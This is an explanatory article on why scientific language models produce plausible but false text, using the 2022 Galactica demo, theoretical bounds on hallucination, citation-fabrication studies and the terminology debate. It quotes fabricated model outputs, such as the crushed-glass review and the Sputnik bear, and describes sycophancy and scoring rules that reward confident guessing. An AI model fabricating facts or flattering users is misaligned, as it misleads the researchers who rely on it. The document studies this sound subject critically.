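# Plausible but wrong output from scientific language models, and whether public demos test them fairly

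## The Galactica demo of November 2022

Language models can write false text that looks like science, with equations, references and a confident summary. Such output is plausible but wrong when nothing in its wording or form would show a competent reader that it is false. Engineers usually use the word "hallucination" for false content that a model presents as fact. An early and much-discussed case is Galactica, a language model for science. Meta AI opened it to the public on 15 November 2022 and took it offline two days later.

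### From prompt to text

A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Developers train the model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a very large body of writing well. To generate text, a user supplies an opening, called the prompt. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, the software picks one and adds it to the end, and the model runs again on the longer text. Repeating these steps can produce a whole article.

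The model doesn't look anything up as it generates text. In *Galactic dreams, encyclopedic reality*, an article for the newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteer editors write for one another, JPxG, Cuerden and colleagues (2022) give the example of a prompt that begins "The reason Richard Nixon decided to invade Canada is because". A language model will go on to discuss the American invasion of Canada in 1971, which never happened, because such a discussion is the most likely text to follow those words.

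Galactica was a base model, a language model that has learned only to continue text. Developers who want a helpful assistant usually train such a model further on examples of requests with good answers, which is called instruction tuning. Without this stage, a model given a question writes whatever might plausibly follow it in a document, which may or may not be a correct answer. Ross Taylor, the first author of the paper that introduced Galactica, later described the launch as a demo of "a base model without checks", in a comment that Willison (2023) reproduced.

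### What Meta built

The team behind Galactica worked at Papers with Code, a Meta-affiliated website that pairs research papers with their software. They were concerned about information overload. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers were submitting an average of 516 papers a day to a single preprint server in May 2022. Search engines find documents but do not organise their contents, so scientists depend on encyclopedias, review articles and databases, all of which take a lot of human work.

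The team instead proposed storing the literature in a model's parameters and letting researchers question it directly. The model could then write the reviews and encyclopedia articles itself, and perhaps find connections between papers that nobody had read together. Taylor and colleagues expected this to become "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge". They thought future models would probably also need to retrieve documents before answering, as some systems already did, but they wanted to see how well a model could do with its parameters alone.

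The team trained five Galactica models, ranging from 125 million to 120 billion parameters, on a corpus of 106 billion tokens. About 88 billion of these tokens (83%) came from 48 million papers, and most of the rest came from academic code, reference works and databases of molecules and proteins. General web pages made up about 1%. The team deliberately kept the corpus small for the time, expecting carefully chosen scientific text to help more than a much larger amount of text from the open web. They trained on the full corpus a little more than four times. The largest model beat bigger general-purpose models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, on several scientific benchmarks.

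The way Galactica handles citations is relevant to what testers later saw. In the training text, each citation appears as the cited paper's title and its first author's surname, between markers that open and close the reference. To cite something, the model therefore generates a title token by token, and it can generate one that belongs to no real paper. Taylor and colleagues also tried identification codes in place of titles. Titles gave more accurate citations overall but were more prone to hallucination in the smaller models. The team chose titles and noted the trade-off.

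The other feature is a marker for step-by-step working. One example in the paper asks how much force, beyond its own weight, it takes to lift a 35 mm needle off the surface of water. The answer gives the formula for surface tension, rearranges it, includes a short program to do the multiplication, and ends with 0.0051 newtons. An ordinary computer could run that program to calculate the figure, but the team left this option switched off in their experiments, so the model had to predict the results of its sums as it predicted everything else.

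Taylor and colleagues also added about 358 million tokens of sample tasks to the training text, such as questions with answers and papers with summaries, so that the model would respond sensibly to common requests without further preparation. They left instruction tuning to later work and did not present the sample tasks as a substitute for it. They trusted Galactica enough to use it on their own paper, where it suggested missing citations and helped with the abstract and conclusion.

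### The launch

Papers with Code announced Galactica on Tuesday 15 November and put up a website with a text box. This was an open demo, in which any member of the public could choose the questions. Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) reports that visitors could ask for literature reviews, wiki articles, lecture notes or answers to questions, and that the site described Galactica as a new way to reach and work with "what we know about the universe". The Decoder's *Galactica is an open source language model for scientific progress* adds some simpler uses from the launch material. A researcher could describe a half-remembered paper and get a possible match, or ask which work to cite for a given point.

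On launch day, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that a user could type in a text and Galactica "will generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism* (2022), an entry on a statistics blog at Columbia University, reproduces the post in a long quotation from MIT Technology Review.

The site carried warnings. AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science* reports that this line appeared under every output: "WARNING: Outputs may be unreliable! Language Models are prone to hallucinate text." A separate section on limitations advised users to verify what they got. Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense* quotes its statement that "There are no guarantees for truthful or reliable output from language models", including those trained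 on high-quality data, like Galactica. The section also cautioned that text could look authentic and highly confident and still be wrong. A visitor who read the whole site therefore had fair notice of the problem, though the site also invited visitors to generate a wiki article.

The demo also filtered requests by topic, but this filter did not check whether answers were true. Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* reported that requests about racism or AIDS returned a notice that the query "didn't pass our content filters" and a reminder that this was a scientific language model. The computer scientist Willie Agnew got the same refusal for "queer theory", according to Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible*.

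Some early users were pleased. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter that collected both positive and negative reactions, quotes Jim Fan, a researcher at the chip company Nvidia, who called the model "a huge milestone". The Princeton astrophysicist Miles Cranmer also welcomed it, but told people never to trust the output as is and to treat it as an advanced search of incomplete secondary sources. His comment appears in the MIT Technology Review article, which is available in French translation in the AI Incident Database. Enric Domingo, a machine learning engineer, at first found Galactica a very interesting way to approach new topics and liked that it gave its sources, Silicon Republic (2022) reported. As he tested it further, he noticed that references appeared only in the wiki articles, and he came to suspect that many of them were inaccurate or missing.

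### What testers got back

The most complete record is from the first day. In *Experiment with GALACTICA* (Davis, 2022), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published two prompts with the full output and his corrections. He first asked for a "wiki article on experiment to determine gravitational constant". Galactica produced an article under that heading, but it described a NASA mission to test general relativity. The article abbreviated the mission's name to GP-B and then included a warning not to confuse it with Gravity Probe B, which is the same mission.

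Much of the article was right. Gravity Probe B was a real satellite that tested the two effects named in the article, the physicist Leonard Schiff proposed it, and Francis Everitt led it. But the biographies were false. In the article, Schiff was a graduate student at Princeton in 1960, received his doctorate in 1962 and became a professor at Maryland. In fact, he had received his doctorate from MIT in 1937 and never taught at Maryland. Galactica also wrote that an earlier mission, Gravity Probe A, was cancelled in 1966 because of budget cuts, but NASA launched it in 1976. Davis could confirm that William Fairbank was a physicist at Stanford, but not whether he had ever helped propose gravity experiments.

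His second prompt was "wiki article on transit of venus". The article began by correctly defining a transit as Venus passing directly between the Earth and the Sun. It then credited the first recorded transit, in 362 BC, to the Greek astronomer Aristarchus, who was born about fifty years later. It was also impossible to observe a transit before the invention of the telescope. The article went on to list dozens more transits, many in consecutive years, before breaking off in the middle of a date. Transits of Venus come in pairs eight years apart, with more than a century between pairs. Two of the listed years, 1631 and 1639, are genuine. The article also gave 1882 as the last known transit, just above a picture caption for the transit of 2004.

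Almost any reader would suspect the long list of dates, but hardly anyone would question the account of Schiff's career. Both outputs came from the simplest possible request, in the format the website suggested.

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, tested Galactica on his own specialty by asking about estimating realistic 3D avatars of clothed people from a single image or video. According to AI Business, Galactica cited a paper and a software repository by Albert Pumarola, a real researcher at Meta. Neither existed. In another test, it produced an abstract for a paper by Thiemo Alldieck, a real researcher at Google, and that paper did not exist either. Such fabricated references differ from real works cited for something they do not say. Black concluded, "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative." He said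 he was posting a few of his experiments, so his thread shows that the fault occurred on ordinary expert questions, but not how often.

The one percentage in circulation is less well supported. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, had Galactica write a Wikipedia-style biography of him and judged 85% of it false, though plausibly phrased. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reports the figure but not the prompt or the list of statements Marcus counted. He was in a position to know the facts, but one person's tally for one article cannot serve as an error rate for the model.

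Others who tried Galactica on their own subjects report similar results. Two researchers writing in The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* asked it to explain technical concepts from their fields. The explanations used all the right buzzwords but got the details wrong, for instance by attributing features of one algorithm to a related one. The Wikipedia editors, JPxG and colleagues, requested an article about their own newspaper. They found the prose indistinguishable from a person's, but it included the false claim that the newspaper, which has only ever existed online, began in print. They did not save the output, so this case rests on their memory.

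The most widely shared examples differed in that the user had put the falsehood into the prompt. Someone on a technology forum asked for a wiki article on bears in space. According to Al-Sibai's *Facebook Takes Down AI That Churns Out Fake Academic Papers*, Galactica responded with the story of a Soviet bear, "Bars", who flew aboard Sputnik 2. The animal on that flight was the dog Laika. David Chapman, who has a doctorate in AI from MIT, shared the article, and Marcus shared it again in *A Few Words About Bullshit*, along with examples from his friend Andrew Sundstrom. Another user asked for research on the benefits of eating crushed glass. JPxG and colleagues quote the output, which called crushed glass "a source of dietary silicon", said it was good for bones, and cited a review article summarising trials in which pigs gained weight and died less often on a diet that included it. They remark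 that if crushed glass were good for anyone, papers about it would probably look like this.

### The withdrawal

Meta took the demo down on Thursday 17 November, early in the morning according to Vice. Papers with Code thanked everyone for trying it, said it had "paused the demo for now", and added that the models remained available to researchers who wanted to learn more or reproduce the paper's results. LeCun's announcement was sourer: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reprints the Papers with Code statement in full.

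People at Meta have since given different reasons for withdrawing the demo. LeCun said that abuse on Twitter had left the team distraught, according to Gizmodo. Joelle Pineau, then head of AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat (2023) that the company wanted to make sure nobody was misled into using the model.

The pause applied only to the website. The model files were on public download sites, although some coverage gave the impression that researchers would now have to ask for access. Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, went on experimenting after the demo had closed, using one of the smaller models in a copy hosted by the company Hugging Face. When she prompted it for the number of spacecraft flybys of Pluto to date, it generated text attributing 17 to the New Horizons probe. The true number is one. Her results are some evidence about the Galactica family, though a small model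 is a poor guide to what the largest could do.

Anyone can still download the largest Galactica model. Its page, Meta AI's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, listed 701 downloads in one month in 2026. The licence forbids commercial use, and the documentation advises developers against building products on the model without safeguards. The documentation also describes the model's flaws more openly than the launch did. It states that Galactica is "often prone to hallucination" and that training on good academic text does not prevent this, especially for concepts that few papers cite.

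The argument over those two days mixed three questions that need separate answers. The first is whether a wrong doctorate, an invented paper under a real name and a review of the benefits of eating glass are one kind of error or several, and what to call them. The second is how much harm a release does, given that comparable language models were already free to download and Galactica itself remained available. The third is whether such a trial is fair to the model. LeCun held that Galactica was not meant for the quick tests that people were posting. Davis replied, in an exchange that The Algorithmic Bridge preserves, that if its creators did not want users to submit titles for wiki articles, the home page "should not invite them to submit a title for a wiki".

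## How a language model comes to write a convincing falsehood

A wrong doctorate, an invented paper and a review in praise of eating glass are different kinds of error, and a reader has to check for each in a different way. All of them can be plausible but wrong, with nothing in their wording or form to reveal the error. Schiff's invented career fits that description, but the long list of transits of Venus does not. The glass review has the right form, so a reader can recognize the error only from prior knowledge about glass.

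### Five kinds of error

A fabricated reference, like the paper Galactica credited to Albert Pumarola, often has real parts. In 2023, Walters and Wilder checked 636 references generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The fabricated ones often combined real authors with fictitious titles, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), and always named real journals, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). Searching for the title is usually enough to expose such a reference.

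A search does not help when the model misuses a real reference, because the paper exists. Somebody has to read it to find out that it doesn't support the sentence that cites it. Some references are only partly real. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gave the exact title of a published cardiovascular study with the database number of a paper on orthodontics.

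The false biography of Schiff, inside a largely accurate article on a real satellite, is a case of wrong details in a correct frame.

A proof can contain an invalid step that looks valid. A classroom example starts from *a* = *b*. Multiplying both sides by *a*, subtracting *b*² and factorising gives (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*). Cancelling (*a* − *b*) gives *a* + *b* = *b*, so 2 = 1. Every line looks like ordinary algebra, but the cancellation divides by zero. In a twenty-page proof, the quantity that equals zero may have a name that makes this hard to notice.

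A model can summarize a mouse experiment accurately until the last line, then overstate the conclusion by claiming a benefit for patients. Training can make this worse. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* describes sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which models acquire from training on human feedback. It warns that a researcher who offers an interpretation and asks for criticism may get agreement instead.

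### What training rewards

During training, the software compares the model's predictions with the token that comes next in a text and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average penalty. The penalty does not depend on whether a statement is true, so training favors true statements only to the extent that they are common in the text.

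Millions of documents in Galactica's corpus had abstracts, formulas and citations, so the model had many examples from which to learn the form of a scientific paper. Probably very few documents gave the year in which Leonard Schiff received his doctorate. A model can learn from many other biographies that a physicist has a doctorate, awarded by a university in a particular year. If it has not stored the right year, it spreads its probability over several likely ones.

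The software still has to pick a year. Before the choice, the probabilities reflect the uncertainty, but afterwards the text contains only the chosen year, in the same confident sentence that would have carried the correct one. The model then continues from the text so far. Once that text included Schiff being a graduate student at Princeton in 1960, a doctorate in 1962 was a likely next event. This is probably why his false career is so consistent.

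### A lower bound on errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved that a base model would make errors even if every training statement were true, so false statements in the training data cannot be the only cause. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI and the fourth at Georgia Tech.

Their proof compares generating statements with sorting them. Take a mixture in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can sort this mixture: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and label it an error otherwise. Then

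error rate in generation ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their actual share of the training distribution.

The sorter can err by accepting errors or by rejecting valid statements. Each accepted error has a generation probability above 1/|E|, so if the sorter accepts a tenth of all errors, the model generates those errors at least a tenth of the time. When the sorter rejects valid statements, a well-calibrated model must still place the probability that belongs to them below the threshold. The valid statements there can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest falls on errors. The factor of 2 appears because each half of the mixture counts for half of the sorting score.

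The bound matters for facts like birthdays. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about half a percent. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, the model has no way to sort the right date from the wrong ones, and the bound on generation errors is high. Spelling is easier to sort because it follows patterns that the model sees constantly.

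For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler rule: the error rate should be at least about the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The rule rests on an estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose someone records 100 visits to a bird feeder, and 20 are by species that came only once. The chance that the next visitor belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in a corpus helps estimate how many facts are missing from it.

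The full theorem subtracts some corrections, one of which is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for *N* training examples, or about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for a hundred million. The theorem also assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that each can be written in only one way. It explains why errors concentrate on rare facts, but it cannot predict the error rate of a real scientific assistant.

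The bound does not make hallucination inevitable, although some writers have argued that it does. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could answer "I don't know" to everything else and never be wrong. The bound does not apply to such a program because the program is not calibrated to its training text. It does apply to base models such as Galactica.

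Language models also make errors that missing facts don't explain. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word in chunks rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, reliably gets 1.

### Galactica's citation test

Galactica's own evaluation is a good test of the idea that language models get rare facts wrong. Taylor and colleagues checked whether the model could name the right paper on three sets of questions. The first had 644 machine learning methods and datasets, each paired with the paper that introduced it. The second had 110 concepts from other sciences. The third had 1,869 passages from real papers, each cut off just before a citation, and the model had to name the cited work.

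The largest Galactica model named the right paper in 51.9%, 69.1% and 36.6% of cases. An ordinary keyword search over the same literature found the right paper in 30.9%, 17.3% and 5.3%. A neural search system that the team had tuned for the task did better than keyword search on the cut-off passages, with 8.2%, but worse on the other two sets. By this measure, Galactica was much better at finding a paper than either search system.

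The comparison counts only successes, though. A search engine returns documents from its index, so even a wrong result is a real paper, whereas Galactica generated titles, so its wrong answers could be real papers or inventions. On the cut-off passages, a miss may also be a good suggestion, because several papers can support the same sentence and only the one originally cited was scored as correct. The 63.4% miss rate on that set therefore doesn't measure how often Galactica fabricated references.

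In an appendix, Taylor and colleagues describe training a smaller model, with 6.7 billion parameters, and asking it for the papers behind 1,705 machine learning methods. They divided the answers into correct, "hallucinated" and "incorrect". They do not define the last two labels, but "hallucinated" probably means that no paper has that title, and "incorrect" that the title belongs to the wrong paper.

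| Citations of the right paper in the data | Correct | "Hallucinated" | "Incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 54.5% | 31.7% |
| 10 to 24 | 43.0% | 15.8% | 41.2% |
| 100 to 499 | 64.6% | 8.3% | 27.1% |
| 500 or more | 78.6% | 0.0% | 21.4% |

This is the pattern the theory predicts. When a paper was cited only once in the data, more than half the answers were apparently invented. For the most famous papers, none were, although about a fifth were still wrong.

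The team ran the same test with identification codes in place of titles. For papers with a single citation, hallucinated answers fell to 3.5%, but incorrect ones rose to 94.7% and correct ones fell to 1.8%. With codes, the model mostly gave irrelevant real papers instead of invented ones. This might not be better for users, because searching for an invented title can at least reveal that the paper doesn't exist.

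Galactica was also biased toward well-known papers, especially in its smaller versions. Taylor and colleagues found that some of this bias remained in the largest version, and wrote that the model would probably need additions before being used in a finished product.

Their other relevant result comes from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The largest Galactica model chose the true answer 26% of the time, while two larger general-purpose models, OPT and BLOOM, scored 21% and 19%. Taylor and colleagues called this performance low. Because they had chosen the corpus carefully, they concluded that "data alone does not cause language models to struggle at this task". The theorem, which came three years later, gives a reason to expect this.

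### Temperature

The output also depends on how the software picks from the model's probabilities, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most probable candidate, and at the limit of zero the software always picks it.

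Suppose a model has four candidate references with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is right. If the model always takes the top candidate, it gives the right reference every time. If it samples at a temperature of 1, it gives the right reference half the time. At a temperature of 0.7, each probability is raised to the power 1/0.7, which gives about 0.37, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.04. The right reference has 61% of the total, so the model picks it 61% of the time. The model's accuracy therefore depends on how its output is sampled, even when its stored knowledge stays the same.

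In practice, language models generate a reference token by token rather than choosing it whole, so small chances of error add up over a title. If a title has ten tokens and the correct one has a 95% probability at each step, the whole title comes out correctly about 60% of the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.7, this rises to about 86% if a single alternative token has the remaining 5% at each step.

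A low temperature doesn't supply missing knowledge, however. If the right reference is one of the two with a probability of 0.2, always taking the top candidate gives the wrong paper every time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 finds the right one in 16% of attempts, and sampling at 1 finds it in 20%. Lowering the temperature makes answers more repeatable, but more accurate only when the top candidate is correct.

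Variation between a model's answers to the same question can show that they are unreliable. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as he was born in the autumn. Anyone who saw all three answers would know not to trust any of them, but most users ask only once and so would not see the disagreement.

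### Why later training leaves some of the problem

Meta released a base model as an assistant. Developers usually train the model further first, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but an answer with errors could still score higher than an abstention.

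The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would pick o4-mini, the less reliable model. It answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

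*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to training on human feedback. If the people or programs that rate answers give higher scores to long and confident ones, training will push a model towards detailed fabrications, whatever the benchmarks measure.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to put the scoring rule in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model should then answer only if its chance of being right is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, an error costs 3 points, and at 90% it costs 9. (The 2025 version gives the first of these penalties as 2, which does not fit its own formula.)

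An experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 used a simple safeguard. The model answers a question twice, compares its two answers and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard appeared to make the models worse, because it reduced accuracy as well as errors. Once the questions stated the scoring rule, the models scored better with the safeguard at every penalty. (With no penalty for errors, the model picked the better answer instead of abstaining.) Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

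The experiment is good evidence that the scoring rule changes which version of a model looks best, but weaker evidence that scoring explains why models hallucinate, because nobody retrained a model under the new rule. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

Critics have also objected to the proposal's cost. Wei Xing, quoted in Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, accepts that it could suit systems that run critical business operations, where a false answer costs more than the extra computing needed to assess uncertainty, but he doubts the same is true of consumer products. Futurism adds that AI companies with modest revenues could hardly sustain higher running costs while annoying their users. This objection concerns the business case and doesn't challenge the explanation of why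 models produce falsehoods. A scientific assistant is also closer to the critical systems Xing describes than to a chatbot for casual questions.

### What the remedies remove and what they leave

Topaz and colleagues tested how often 26 models released between 2023 and 2026 fabricate references when they have to rely on memory. The test was much like Galactica's cut-off passages. They removed a reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked the models for the missing one in full, with no web search. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that could not be found in any of four bibliographic indexes, and only 14.9% were correct in every detail. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses named a paper that could not be found and 31.8% were fully correct. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of fully correct responses, at 54.6%.

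The test was hard. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the team removed was itself a published fabrication, so there may have been no obvious paper to find. The models seem to have generated new fabrications rather than repeating the published ones, since the titles bore little resemblance to each other. On the other hand, the team didn't check whether the real papers supported the passages, so misused references do not count as errors in these figures.

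The models also made errors within real references. Claude Opus 4.6 found a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% of responses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 76.6%, but Opus 4.6 listed the authors correctly in 78.7% of those references and Sonnet 4.5 in only 28.7%. Across all the models, the most common error was a correct first author followed by invented coauthors. This fits the account of rare facts, since most papers name only a work's first author in the text and list the others in the references.

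Retrieval is the most direct remedy. The system searches a database and puts the results into the prompt, so the model no longer has to recall a rare title. But the model still writes the answer token by token. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model with access to a database can still corrupt a record while processing the results. To avoid this, Topaz and colleagues suggest taking the full record from the database instead of letting the model complete it. Even when the record is correct, the model may cite it for a claim it doesn't support. On ALCE, a benchmark from 2023, the best systems gave complete supporting citations for only about half of their answers.

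A model that has learned to search may also produce more fake references when it can't. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared open models from 2025 with their 2026 successors on research mathematics, without internet access. The share of references that were fake rose from 10.2% to 20.1% for DeepSeek and from 5.3% to 13.8% for Kimi. It barely changed for one pair of Qwen models and fell from 22.2% to 14.7% for another. But the newer models cited so much more that the number of fake references per answer rose in all four pairs. The researchers guess that training with search tools taught the models to cite routinely and that the models keep doing so without the tools, but they did not test this explanation.

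Tools such as calculators and programming languages remove slips in arithmetic, but they don't correct a wrong formula supplied by the model. In Galactica's needle problem, a computer would multiply 0.0728 by twice 0.035 and get 0.0051 newtons. The factor of two accounts for water touching the needle along both sides. If the model left it out, the computer would accurately calculate 0.0025, half the correct value. Taylor and colleagues found that their model made more errors when it adopted one style of training example that handed each sum to a program, apparently because it wrote too many programs. Longer workings also gave it more chances to make a mistake.

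Developers can train a model to abstain, which replaces some false answers with no answer. In the biomedical test, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the requests, and only one other model declined more than 3%. Opus 4.8 also had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated. A user sees far fewer fabricated references, but gets no help with about half the requests and still has to check the remaining answers.

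Models differ widely in their ability to recognise an unfamiliar name. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented names of microbes and explicitly allowed "NA" as a reply. Overall, 33.6% of the replies described a species that does not exist. The rate ranged from 0.5% for the best model, GPT-5-nano, to 92% for the worst. GPT-5-nano did slightly better than the much larger GPT-5, so this ability does not seem to depend on size alone. However, a model that replied "NA" to everything would get a perfect score on this test, so the figures need to be read alongside each model's accuracy on real microbes.

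Asking the same question twice and comparing the answers, as in the SimpleQA experiment, catches made-up claims that change between attempts but misses errors the model makes every time.

Formal checking is the most thorough safeguard against invalid steps, but it applies only in a narrow field. The author writes each step of a proof in code, and a program such as Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. The cancellation in the false proof that 2 = 1 would fail because Lean requires a proof that *a* − *b* is not zero. Persuasive prose therefore cannot get an invalid step accepted, though the check covers only the theorem as written in code.

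Someone still has to check that the Lean code states the same theorem as the prose. Any claim about all numbers greater than 5 and less than 3 has a valid proof, because there are no such numbers. A mistaken definition can likewise make a theorem apply to nothing, and Lean will still accept the proof. Lean also cannot check a citation, a date or a claim that a result in mice applies to patients, unless someone first turns it into mathematics.

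## Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit: what each name claims

Critics and engineers use several names for a language model's false output, and most of these names imply a theory of its cause. The theories differ on who is to blame and what needs fixing, and some apply equally to the model's true statements.

### Hallucination

Researchers mostly use "hallucination" as a technical term. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) cite a common definition of it as confident output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source material. Kalai and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any plausible falsehood.

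In everyday use, "hallucination" refers to perception, which neither definition mentions. A person who hallucinates sees or hears something that isn't there, and perceives the world normally the rest of the time. Applied to a language model, the word suggests a fault in an otherwise truthful process.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the word "hallucination" in *Stochastic Parrot Galactica* (Bender and Hanna, 2022), a podcast episode from the week after the demo closed. She argued that it implies a program has experiences and makes light of a symptom of serious mental illness. Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, added in 2024 that nothing unusual happens inside a model when its output is false. This is true of a base model, which generates a year for Schiff's doctorate in the same way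 whether the year is right or wrong. The metaphor would fit if researchers found a fault that occurred only with false statements, but next-token prediction does not require one.

Hicks and his co-authors worry about readers who take "hallucination" literally, though people can use a technical term without thinking of its original meaning. If a model misperceives, the obvious fix is to give it better sources, and they think this has helped little.

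### Confabulation

Neurologists use "confabulation" to describe how some patients with damaged memories fill the gaps with invented recollections, without intending to deceive anyone. In 2023, the technology journalist Benj Edwards recommended the word for chatbots because he considered it less misleading than "hallucination".

The name implies that missing knowledge causes the errors. Galactica's citation test fits this explanation well, since apparently invented titles were common for rarely cited papers and absent for the most famous ones. Errors about facts the model does have would count against it, and Liang and colleagues produced many such errors in an experiment with a simulated shop.

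Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues define "confabulation" more narrowly in a 2024 *Nature* paper, as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. Anyone can test for this by asking the same question several times. An error that comes back unchanged every time is not a confabulation under this definition.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater object to this name too, because it implies that only the false answers are gap-filling, when the model produces its correct answers by the same kind of prediction.

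### Bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave "bullshit" a precise meaning in a 1986 essay. Liars have to keep track of the truth to hide it, but bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true, so bullshit can be true. In the passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, the one thing a bullshitter always tries to deceive people about is "his enterprise". For example, a student who bluffs through an essay without doing the reading pretends to inform the reader but is really trying to sound knowledgeable.

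Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied this idea to language models. They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it "hard" if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about his or her agenda, and "soft" if the speaker has no such intention.

They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, those intentions come from its developers, who designed it to produce convincing text rather than accurate text. A rock is also indifferent to truth, but they reply that it doesn't produce sentences that look like assertions. They are less sure about hard bullshit, because that charge requires treating ChatGPT's imitation of a human speaker as something like an intention to deceive.

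The bullshit argument is weakest in its step from a model having no intentions to its being indifferent to truth in a way that matters. A thermometer has no intentions either, yet its reading depends on the temperature. Hicks and his co-authors accept that a bullshitter can be right more often than chance, so their claim is compatible with almost any error rate. Evidence that developers train a model for accuracy and that its statements follow the information it has would count against the claim.

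### An attempt to measure indifference

Some critics base the charge of bullshit on the designers' intentions, because they think a program has no beliefs. Liang and colleagues instead treat the model's internal estimate of what is true as its effective belief, and check whether its claims follow that estimate. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |*r*|

where *r* is the correlation between two quantities. One is the probability that the model gives to a statement being true, which the team reads from its answer to a multiple-choice question. The other is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it.

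Suppose a model rates four statements at 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, *r* is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts the first and last and denies the middle two, *r* is 0 and the index is 1. If it asserts only the two statements it rates as unlikely, *r* is −0.99 and the index is again 0.01. The low index in this last case agrees with Frankfurt, since a consistent liar's statements also depend on what the liar believes to be true.

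The team tested two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, in a simulated shop. The user could see only the prices and asked about a feature. In some cases the assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature, in others that it didn't, and in others it had no information either way. The team compared each model before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

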